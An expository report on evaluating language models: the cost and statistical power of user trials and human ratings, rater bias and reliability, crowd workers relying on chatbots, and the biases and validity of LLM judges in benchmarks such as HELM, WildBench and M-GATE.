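The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. While participants were in the laboratory, developers released four new frontier models. METR points out that building a good biology benchmark can cost as much, with an estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Unlike a benchmark, though, a user test needs new participants for every new model.

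Testing several models together spreads the fixed costs, but it can take more of each person's time. In HALIE's summarization task, having every worker try all four models would have taken two hours per person instead of 30 minutes. People also get better with practice, so researchers have to vary the order of the models and choose them all in advance. A model released a month later can't be compared with the others on equal terms.

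Detecting small differences between models requires very large studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how AI access affects people's performance. The median trial had 110 participants. Suppose that in a trial of that size, half the people use model A and half use model B, each person attempts one task, and about half succeed. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the trial can detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more. Detecting a 5-point gap between two models would take about 3,100 people. Giving each person several tasks reduces that number, but not enough to make such tests routine for dozens of models.

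User tests are thus better suited to checking a score matrix occasionally than to filling it again with every release. METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between, provided that developers can still tighten safeguards if a trial reveals a danger. A holistic benchmark could limit such checks to scenarios like medical advice, where the result depends heavily on what users ask and how they read the reply, and skip scenarios like sorting film reviews, which involve no user.

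*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behavior instead of aiming for statistical power. This would be cheaper and might explain why users fail, but it would not show which of two models serves them better.

### Attempts at a standard

Repeating a user test is difficult even with enough money. A provider may update the model halfway through, and users become more skilled each year. It is also hard to keep control groups from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, warns that search engines now include AI-generated content and that participants may turn to a chatbot after hours. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested shared libraries of tasks, common conventions for control groups, and fixed versions of models that stay available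 for later studies.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) turns similar concerns into 33 guidelines. Researchers should state which people, task, model access and period a result covers, and share their data so that others can rerun the analysis. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines lower the usual significance level from 5% to 0.5%. In the example above, that would raise the number of participants from about 3,100 to 5,300. The stricter threshold would prevent some false positives but make studies even more expensive. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, and the paper acknowledges that AI systems change faster than traditional experiments can follow.

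Tests of AI agents have no common format. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) describes interactive benchmarks as fragmented because they differ in what they record, how they score it and what conclusions they support. It proposes design principles and reporting standards for them.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with three levels: tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and field testing with users. Annotators assessed the dialogues and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST designed an index to combine the assessments into a measure of how well an application maintains its performance across real-world contexts and user expectations. The pilot covered seven applications from five organizations and three scenarios,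 one of them a meal planner.

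## Why human ratings stay a small part

Rating a finished answer takes much less time than testing a model with users, yet people rate only a small share of the outputs in holistic benchmarks. Liang and colleagues limited their human ratings to six models, citing time and money. A larger budget would buy more ratings and better raters, but it would do little about raters who share a bias, disagree about what is offensive, or can't tell whether an answer is right.

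### What it would cost to rate the whole matrix

When members of the HELM team tried the summary task, each rating took them about a minute. They allowed 25% more time for slower workers, which came to 31 cents per rating at $15 an hour, and rounded this up to 35 cents. With three raters, each summary cost $1.05, before any platform fees.

Suppose the team had rated every model on every core scenario in this way, using 1,000 outputs for each combination:

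30 models × 16 scenarios × 1,000 outputs × 3 raters × $0.35 = $504,000

This is about 13 times the $38,001 that the team spent on access to commercial models for the whole benchmark. The comparison is rough because the team also used about 19,500 GPU hours to run the open models.

The estimate assumes that every output takes as long to judge as a news summary and that every worker's ratings are usable. The second assumption can be very wrong. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of their 41 crowd workers but still paid them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. If the same share of answers were unusable, rating the whole matrix would cost about $1.15 million.

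Having people rate every model on every scenario would be too expensive, and much of the work would be pointless because multiple-choice answers can be checked automatically. HELM's team spent about $2,730 on the 7,800 ratings it collected. Rating all 30 models on the two summarization scenarios, with the same 100 articles per scenario, would have cost about $6,300. Workers' pay alone therefore doesn't explain why the team stopped at six models, although researchers also spend time preparing such a study and checking the results. A benchmark with HELM's budget could afford to rate every model on the few scenarios that most need human ratings.

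### How many ratings a comparison needs

The number of ratings a benchmark needs depends on how close the models are. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each model needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)² = 15.7 × (s / d)²

ratings. Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and d is the true gap between the two models' averages. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. When HELM's raters scored headlines from 1 to 5 for how well they supported a thesis, the standard deviations for the six models ran from 0.78 to 0.99. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the formula gives:

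| True gap on the 5-point scale | Ratings per model | Pay per model at $0.35 a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 40 | $14 |
| 0.2 | about 250 | $88 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | $350 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many ratings. These figures are probably too low for single ratings, because HELM averaged three raters' scores for each headline, which reduces the spread.

At the same standard deviation, 100 outputs per model are enough to detect a gap of about 0.3 points. On XSUM, the average coherence scores of HELM's six models ranged only from 4.69 to 4.83, so the models' order on coherence means little.

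Researchers can get more from the same budget by having one person rate each output and covering more outputs. Scores vary because some outputs are better than others (variance q) and because raters make errors (variance e). If a study collects N ratings in total, with k raters for each output, then:

variance of a model's average score = (k × q + e) / N

For a fixed number of ratings, the variance is smallest when k is 1. If q and e are equal, using three raters per output instead of one doubles the variance, so the study needs twice as many ratings for the same precision. Several raters per output are still needed to measure agreement or judge individual outputs. Testing both models on the same prompts also helps, because hard prompts then lower both averages. If the two models' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of ratings needed.

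Even an efficient design needs many ratings to separate the best models when they are nearly equal. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations by nine AI systems and one human translator on a scale from 0 to 100. In the best of the formats tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.2 and Algharb, another system, scored 82.6, while two translators who rated the same text differed by 17 points on average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that difference corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15. Confirming a gap of 0.6 points would then take roughly 10,000 ratings of each system if different people rated the two. Instead of collecting that many ratings, a benchmark can declare a tie, which is also more useful to a reader than a ranking based on 0.6 points.

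### New models and repeated studies

The $504,000 plan involves 1.44 million ratings. At a minute each, they would take 100 people six weeks of full-time work. Each new model would need another 48,000 ratings, which would cost $16,800 and take 800 hours. More workers could finish sooner, but the new scores are comparable with the old ones only if the new raters judge the same way the old ones did.

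Human raters may not apply the same standard. Arena's voters have grown stricter over time, and professionals differ too. Zouhar and colleagues gave two groups of translators the same instructions and showed them one translation at a time. One group took 167 seconds per passage and the other took 78. Two raters' scores differed by an average of 13 points in the slower group and 20 in the faster one. They attribute the differences to the people and to the systems they rated, which were not the same in both groups.

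The ReproHum project set out to learn what makes human evaluations repeatable. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project's original plan failed. The team began with 177 papers published between 2018 and 2022 in two leading outlets for language technology research. They then removed unsuitable studies, including those that required specialists such as doctors or would have cost more than about $2,000 to repeat, which left 116 papers.

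Of the 116 papers that Belz and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% had experiments that could be repeated from public information alone. In 59 papers it was unclear how many people had taken part, and in 37 what kind of people they were. Belz and colleagues wrote to each paper's authors, and 39% replied. Some had left their university posts and no longer had the files. Only 15 papers, or 13%, had experiments with all the details the project needed.

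The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. It therefore gave up repeating the studies as they were and planned instead to correct and standardize each experiment, run it twice in different laboratories, and compare the two new results.

These findings mostly concern poor records and careless design, so they don't show that a well-documented evaluation would give a different result if repeated. One of the project's repeat studies, *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), examined the ratings themselves. It repeated an evaluation of how fluent generated texts were, then tried a wider range of participants, the same participants at different times and a different definition of fluency. The results suggested that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its question was ambiguous. Spending more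 on ratings would fix only the first problem.

Holistic benchmarks give other teams a better chance of repeating their human evaluations than most of the papers in the ReproHum sample do. Liang and colleagues published their instructions to raters and all the models' outputs, and promised to release the individual ratings, so another team could at least try to repeat the work.

Rankings may also be easier to repeat than scores. Zouhar and colleagues tested four formats, in which translators saw one to four translations at a time. The weakest system, Laniqo, scored 58.0 when translators saw one translation and 68.7 when they saw two. But the same two systems came first and second in every format, and the same two took the last two places. The human translation, however, rose from fifth place when shown alone to third when shown with two or three others.

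### Careful raters who miss errors

Repeatable ratings can still be wrong. In 2020, the organizers of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, used crowd workers to rate Chinese-to-English translations and a mix of researchers and translators to rate English-to-German ones. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compares these ratings with those based on errors that professional translators marked in ten submissions for each language pair. The two correlated poorly, and human translations ranked first by a large margin in the professionals' results. The professionals also used a more detailed method, so their expertise may account for only part of the difference.

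Better raters don't have to cost more. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, local students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English. The students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, less than the crowd workers cost after the researchers discarded unusable answers. However, the student trial was small, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

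In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer with authority or with hesitation, and others to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

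The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They thought hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, though Hosking and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't show which influences the other, because good answers may also sound more assertive.

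Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers included some answers to the wrong question, and workers rated these lower than the alternative more than 97% of the time. But workers also marked these answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their judgment of each error. Wu and Aji found similar leniency toward factual errors in a test with deliberately flawed answers.

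More ratings of the same kind can make this problem worse. Suppose a cautious model is truly 0.1 points better than an assertive one, but raters give the assertive model an extra 0.2 points for its tone, so it appears 0.1 points better. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, a study would wrongly find the assertive model significantly better about 8% of the time with 40 ratings per model, and about 80% of the time with 1,000.

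Spending more on human ratings helps here only if it buys a different kind of rating. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected group of trained and motivated raters, or carefully combining the verdicts of several raters. They expect these measures to reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Raters who use language models

Crowd workers can also pass their task to a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers written by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests newer researchers may overlook some cases.

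It is hard to establish how widely participants rely on language models. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a survey on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific in which 34% of participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Velutharambath and colleagues' own survey of 155 researchers did not ask respondents to avoid generative AI, and nine said they had used it to fill in parts of the survey.

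All these figures concern written answers. Asking a chatbot for a score from 1 to 5 saves a worker less effort, so the practice may be less common among raters, but it is also harder to notice. The signs researchers reported most often were a style typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, each named by 28 of the 44. Of these, only speed can reveal a copied score. If raters do copy a chatbot's scores, researchers are paying human wages for an LLM's judgments, and agreement between people and LLM judges looks higher than it is.

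Of the 44 researchers who had noticed the problem, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions. About two thirds of those 31 warned workers against using language models, and about a third disabled copying and pasting. These measures make cheating harder, but a worker can still dictate a text to a phone. Raters supervised on site would be more reliable, but they would cost more, and a group that can travel to one office is likely to be less varied than an online crowd.

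### Whose verdict counts

Careful raters can disagree about toxicity and harm. Whether a rater finds a joke about a religion offensive may depend on their faith, politics and experience of such jokes. Liang and colleagues call fairness and similar qualities "complex and contested social constructs" that researchers can measure in many ways.

An average can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose 20 of 100 raters belong to the group that a joke is about. Sixteen of them find it harmful, but only eight of the other 80 do. The overall share is 24%, so the joke would count as harmless under a majority vote, even though 80% of the raters from the targeted group find it harmful. A joke that bothers 24% of every group would get the same score. If half of the raters came from the targeted group, the first joke's share would rise to 45%, even with the same rate of objection within each group.

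HELM used three raters per text. If a benchmark drew three people at random from a large crowd in which about 20% belonged to the targeted group, there would be a 51% chance that none of the three did. Hiring more raters and reporting each group's ratings separately would show where the groups disagree. But to estimate one group's view of one joke to within 10 percentage points, a benchmark would need up to about 100 raters from that group.

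With enough money, a benchmark could do this for many groups, but someone would still have to decide whose objection should count. If raters use chatbots, their views could also look more alike than they are. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 24 of the 127 researchers who commented on the effects of AI-written answers said these answers are more uniform.

### Answers that raters can't check

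Evaluation also becomes harder as models approach or exceed their raters' abilities. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study already agreed least about factual errors. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 for these errors and 0.94 for refusals to answer, which are easy to recognize.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators clearly preferred human translations. In Zouhar and colleagues' more recent trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb scored higher than the professional human translation in all four formats. We can't tell from the average scores alone whether these systems translated the texts better than the person did or the raters overlooked some of the systems' mistakes.

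Gemini's lead over the human translation shrank as raters saw more translations at once, from 4.9 points with one on the screen to 4.2 with two, 1.9 with three and 1.4 with four. This may be because raters miss some of the machine's errors when they have no other translation to compare it with. But the differences are small given how much the raters disagreed, and Zouhar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

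A crowd worker who rates a legal argument may not know enough law to judge it and has to rely on how convincing it sounds. Benchmark developers can hire a lawyer instead, which solves the problem as long as the lawyer can check the answer in a reasonable time. Paying more no longer helps once a model's work is too difficult or too long for any available expert to check. Some tasks avoid this problem because a program can test the result, for instance by running code the model wrote.

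### Why machine translation keeps its raters

WMT's organizers have faced many of these problems and still base their official ranking on human judgment. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published automatic scores first, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, so that participants could write up their systems, but they wrote that the human evaluation "is more reliable and will supersede these results". One reason is that some systems produce several candidate translations and use an automatic measure to choose among them. An automatic ranking may favor these systems because their output was already selected to score well on such measures.

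The 2025 competition covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators evaluated translations for half of the pairs. For most of these, they marked each error as minor or major and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Marking errors makes raters look for specific faults before they score a translation, so first impressions may influence the score less.

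The organizers have also looked for ways to make rating faster. In a trial by Zouhar and colleagues, some of whom help to run WMT, showing three translations at once cut the average time from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds per translated passage, because raters had to read the original only once. At that rate, rating ten translations of each of the trial's 97 passages once would take 14.5 hours instead of 21. Raters also disagreed less. However, showing translations together introduces a slight bias, because a strong translation lowers the scores of the others.

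For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submitted systems except obvious outliers, using this side-by-side method and giving progressively fewer ratings to weaker systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, cites the resulting report under the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". Such a plan can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. Suppose that, by the power formula, 40 ratings each are enough to rule out the eight weakest of ten systems, while the two best are 0.1 points apart and need 1,000 each. The total is 2,320 ratings, compared with 10,000 if every system gets 1,000.

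Human ratings are easier to organize for WMT than for a holistic benchmark. WMT tests one task, so the same kind of professional can rate all the systems for a language pair, and the submissions arrive together once a year. Rating outputs on HELM's scenarios would require people who know law, medicine and many other subjects, and developers release new models all year. Even so, WMT's example suggests that a holistic benchmark could hold a yearly round of ratings for a few of its open-ended scenarios.

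People's opinions are the only standard for some qualities, such as whether a story is moving or an assistant is pleasant to talk to. By contrast, a factual claim is true or false whatever raters think, so a more accurate method of checking could replace them. HELM left out most of the qualities that depend on opinion, which also reduced its need for raters. A program can try to predict how readers and users will react, but researchers have to collect real reactions to find out whether the predictions are right, and collect them again when tastes change.

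## Language models as judges in place of raters

An LLM judge costs little and can score a new model on the day it comes out. The first HELM scored open-ended answers with ROUGE or gave them to crowd workers, but later HELM benchmarks use LLM judges for many such answers.

### From prompt to score

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language skills, shows how a judge works. The tested model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Judges compare the two English sentences. In one example, the speaker says he isn't accusing a man of lying, but that the man's figures don't quite match the source documents. The judge's prompt contains:

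- an instruction to score how well the meaning survived, whatever the wording
- a description of each score from 1 to 5
- the original sentence and, for most items, a statement of what has to survive, here a hint of dishonesty that the speaker could deny
- for some items, sample translations with the scores they deserve
- the sentence that came back.

The judge replies with a score and a short explanation. "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match" deserves a 3, because the hint of an accusation has disappeared. The judge writes the score first, so the explanation can't influence it, and a program reads only the score. *WildBench* (2024), a test built from real users' requests, instead has the judge analyse each answer step by step, using a checklist of questions written for that request.

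WildBench also has a pairwise version with five possible verdicts, from much better to much worse. Comparing every pair among 30 models would take 435 comparisons per request, so WildBench compares each model with only the same three baseline models.

M-GATE averages the scores of a jury of three small models, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but not of faults that all three share.

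Using language models as judges became popular after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions for chat models, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) credits them with showing that strong models agree substantially with human preferences but have systematic biases. They examined biases related to an answer's position, its length and whether the judge wrote it, which are still among the main ones researchers test for.

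### How HELM adopted judges

The first HELM measured toxicity with a program that received only the output. A judge can also read the request, which matters for safety because a sentence that is harmless in reply to one question may be dangerous in reply to another. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) combined five existing benchmarks that cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and tested 24 models on them. Full results had previously been public for only 17 of the 120 model-benchmark pairs.

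| Benchmark | Test items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions about social bias | program, multiple choice |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 unsafe prompts | judge, harmfulness |
| HarmBench | 321 unsafe prompts | judge, harmfulness |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful answers | judge, harmfulness |
| XSTest | 450 safe or unsafe prompts | judge, helpfulness and harmlessness |

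XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A good model should answer these and refuse unsafe requests. A program that looks for alarming words can't tell the two apart.

HELM's software has GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B score each of these answers, then averages the two scores. Both judges are also among the 24 models the benchmark ranks.

HELM Capabilities adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make a jury of three, and again averages the scores. It uses this jury for two of its five scenarios, and the judge's task is very different in each. In Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the judge checks the model's result against a stored answer. Exact match would fail because, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes, the same quantity can appear as 1 + π or π + 1. WildBench has no definitive stored answers, so the judge has to assess quality as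 a rater would.

*WildBench* and *Omni-MATH* (2024) each tested their own judges. *WildBench* reports a closer match with human-based evaluation than ArenaHard, whose correlation was 0.91. *Omni-MATH* offers a cheaper judge, Omni-Judge, which ranked the tested models in the same order as GPT-4o did. Because this is agreement between two language models, it is little evidence of whether people would accept either one's verdicts. Neither test covers HELM's jury, and rankings can match closely even when a judge makes many mistakes on single answers.

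### Order and length

Some judges tend to prefer whichever answer comes first. Suppose two models are equally good and a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If model A's answer always comes first, A appears to win 60% of the comparisons. Showing every pair in both orders brings A back to 50% but doubles the number of judgments. Judges that score one answer at a time, as HELM's do, avoid this problem.

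In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 answers from 25 models on five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of the same answers. One trait was verbosity, which covered unnecessary disclaimers and offers of further help as well as length. The model judges' average verbosity rating for each model correlated at 0.87 with that model's average word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

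This looks like a strong length bias, but much of the gap may come from noise in the human ratings. Their reliability, which estimates how well a second set of such ratings would reproduce the first, was only 0.31 for verbosity. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability gives a rough estimate of what it would be without the noise:

0.44 / √0.31 = 0.79

That is much closer to the judges' 0.87. The judges' ratings of responsiveness, or how well an answer engages with the user, hardly depended on length or formatting. Contreras did not ask for ratings of overall quality, where Dekoninck and colleagues had found that earlier LLM judges rewarded length slightly more than people did.

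WildBench counters the bias toward longer answers by turning a slight win into a tie when the winning answer is much longer. The rule also cancels some deserved wins, where the longer answer is slightly better because it explains more.

### Favoring related models

Burkert and colleagues tested whether judges favor models from their own company by comparing each judge's score with the average of the other two judges' scores for the same translation. Judges gave their own company's models 0.025 points more on the 1-to-5 scale. Most of the effect came from Google's judge. In a three-judge average, the effect shrinks to about 0.008 points, compared with a range of about 1.7 points between the tested models' averages on the harder half of the sentences. The task may leave little room for favoritism because the judges see only a short English text, which has a less recognizable style than a longer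 answer.

This test can't detect a preference that all three judges share. Contreras found a possible example after asking the 25 models to describe their own behavior. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Language models may share an idea of a good assistant that people don't entirely share. The evidence is thin, since the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. If the bias is real, adding judges from more companies would not remove it, and high agreement among the judges would not rule it out.

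### Leniency and strictness

Model judges can be more generous or more harsh than human raters. Tiwari had two small open models score answers from 0 to 100. On average, LLaMA-3-8B gave 23 points more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B gave 9.5 more. M-GATE's jury gave scores 0.21 points lower than people did on a 1-to-5 scale.

Burkert and colleagues argue that their jury's strictness doesn't affect the ranking of models because the same judges score all of them. That is true if the jury is equally strict with every model, but its strictness can still distort comparisons between languages, which M-GATE is also meant to support. The jury scored translations through widely used languages such as German and Japanese 0.29 points lower than people did, but showed no difference for languages with little text online, such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha. In this sample, the gap between the two groups was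 therefore about 0.3 points smaller in the jury's scores than in the human raters' scores.

### Sensitivity to the instructions and the judge

The criteria in the judge's prompt can change what a benchmark rewards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that under WildBench's criteria, a reply of "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. A model that guesses would then score higher than one that admits ignorance, the opposite of what the Omniscience Index rewards. Human raters who followed the same criteria would produce the same result.

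The judging procedure can also affect how well a language model agrees with human raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems that both run on GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury combines verdicts from several judging strategies. When they rated the conciseness of 594 summaries of Java code, CodeVisionary's agreement with the human label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53, close to a human rater's 0.56. SE-Jury's was −0.19, which is worse than chance.

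Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that process sound and images, has different judges score the same models by the same criteria. On one task, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct beat MiMo-V2-Omni 67.2 to 52.6 when GPT-5 was the judge, but lost 48.0 to 52.6 when GLM-5 was. The two judges' scores were much closer on most other tasks.

Benchmark maintainers therefore can't replace a judge and keep adding new models to the same table. Burkert and colleagues store every translation so that a new jury can rescore it. They also plan to check each new judge against the remaining judges and human ratings before using it.

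### Consistent judges can be wrong

Tiwari measured separately whether a model judge gives the same answer the same score each time and whether its scores agree with people's. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 answers three times, and nine people scored the same answers.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average distance from people's score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
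| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 |

The more consistent judge was the less accurate one by both measures. A program that gave every answer 50 points would be perfectly consistent.

The low correlations don't carry over to today's best models. Both judges are small and old, and all the answers came from an instruction-trained version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The raters also agreed unusually closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, compared with 0.71 for the professional linguists who checked M-GATE's judges. Even so, Tiwari gives a good reason not to treat repeated scores, or agreement between judges, as evidence that the scores are right.

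### Why averages make judges look better

For M-GATE, three linguists scored 300 translations without seeing the judges' scores. The average score of the three judges correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average, while the scores of two individual linguists correlated at about 0.71. Burkert and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other.

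This comparison overstates how well the judges do. Averaging three linguists' scores cancels some of their individual errors, so the average is easier to match than a single linguist's scores. Averaging three judges' scores helps in the same way. The figure of 0.71 involves neither kind of averaging. A fair comparison is between one judge and one linguist, and that correlation was only about 0.65.

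The same point follows from the formula for the correlation between the averages of two panels with k members each:

correlation of averages = k × c / √((1 + (k − 1) × a) × (1 + (k − 1) × b))

Here c is the typical correlation between a member of one panel and a member of the other, and a and b are the typical correlations within each panel. The judges had a correlation of 0.83 with each other, so the formula gives:

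3 × 0.65 / √((1 + 2 × 0.83) × (1 + 2 × 0.71)) = 0.77

This is almost exactly the reported 0.78. If a second panel of three linguists had replaced the judges, a, b and c would all be 0.71, and the result would be 0.88.

| Who is compared | One against one | Average of three against average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Linguists with linguists | 0.71 | 0.88 (calculated) |
| Judges with linguists | 0.65 | 0.78 |

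On either basis, the judges agree with the linguists somewhat less than linguists agree with each other. They may still be good enough to rank models, because M-GATE averages scores over many sentences. Averaging GPT-4's scores raised its agreement with raters in HELM Instruct.

The choice of sentences probably helped the judges too. Most translations in normal use score near the top of the scale, but Burkert and colleagues drew equal numbers from four score ranges. Although they call this a more demanding test, it is likely to be an easier one for correlations, because very good and very bad translations are easy to tell apart. The correlation would probably be lower among translations that are nearly all good.

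### Judging whole models

Contreras compared the average ratings that judges and people gave each model. The correlation between these averages had a mean of 0.51 across the five traits. People agreed only modestly with each other about single answers, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43. These results don't show that judges are better at rating models than at rating answers, because the 0.51 measures agreement between judges and people, while the intraclass correlations measure agreement among people.

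Noise in the human ratings also limits how well any judge can do. A perfect judge's expected correlation with the ratings is the square root of their reliability. For guardedness, or how cautious a model is, the reliability was 0.62, so the maximum was about 0.79. The judges did rather well, reaching 0.63. For deference, they reached 0.25 out of a maximum of about 0.56, and the margin of error included zero, so that result is weak even after allowing for the noise.

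### When the raters disagree

A single correlation also mixes clear cases with disputed ones. He et al. separated them in three earlier studies of LLM judges for software work. In one study, six volunteers and GPT-4 rated 400 commit messages, which are programmers' short notes describing changes to their code, on criteria including how well each message explained the reason for the change. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison.

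| Messages | Share | Raters with each other | GPT-4 with the raters' median | One rater with the median of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| All six raters agree | 21% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Scores differ by one point | 29% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Scores differ by two or more | 50% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 scored 0.75 and human raters 0.69, but the comparison favors GPT-4 because the median has less noise than one person's score, as in M-GATE. When He and colleagues gave a human rater the same advantage, the rater reached 0.78. On disputed messages, GPT-4's lead over people shrank from 0.24 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

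GPT-4 did worst on messages on which all six raters agreed. The raters' perfect score in that row is partly an artifact, because the messages were selected for that agreement. When He and colleagues used only five raters to select the messages and tested the sixth, human agreement fell to 0.76, but GPT-4 still scored significantly lower.

Selecting disputed items can make a judge look better even after this correction. In a study of code summaries with three raters, He and colleagues picked out the summaries on which the raters disagreed. On these, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the raters was close to zero. The selection made low agreement among the raters inevitable, but it did not depend on GPT-4-turbo's scores.

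To test this, He and colleagues took summaries on which two raters disagreed and treated the third rater as the judge. This human judge also appeared to beat the raters, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. The human judge was an ordinary rater, so such a lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

Newer models were not clearly better judges. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with CodeVisionary and SE-Jury. Each agreed with people more closely than the best judge from the original study in at most four of nine comparisons. For the explanations in commit messages, the three new models scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. The test somewhat favored the older judges, because the original studies had picked them as the best performers on these same items, and the new models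 had to use the same prompts.

He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), that gives disputed items less weight. It uses the average distance between an item's human ratings and the scores of the judge, of another human rater, and of a program that guesses at random:

HCA = sum of w × (random distance − judge's distance) / sum of w × (random distance − human distance)

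The weight w is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if the difference is negative. In their example, three raters give one item scores of 5, 5 and 5 and another item scores of 4, 4 and 3. The judge gives both items a 4.

| Item | Random distance | Human distance | Judge's distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

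The HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.6, so the judge is 60% of the way from guessing to human agreement. A third item rated 1, 3 and 5 would get no weight, because its ratings are further apart than random guesses would be.

CodeVisionary had an HCA of 1.13 on code readability, meaning that it was closer to the raters than they were to each other. According to He and colleagues, this doesn't necessarily mean that its judgments were more accurate.

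### The case for replacing raters

Burkert and colleagues give volume as one of two main reasons for using judges. M-GATE tests 82 model configurations on 100 sentences in 29 languages, which makes 237,800 translations. Three raters who spent a minute on each would need about 11,900 hours in total. Stanford CRFM estimates that grading a large benchmark can take hundreds of hours of human work, but that using an expensive model as the judge can cost thousands of dollars.

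The second reason to use a language model as the judge is that human standards and the supply of raters change over time, so scores from different years may not be comparable. Arena's voters, for example, became harsher. A benchmark can keep the same model as judge for as long as the provider offers it, and rescore the stored answers with a new one when it has to switch.

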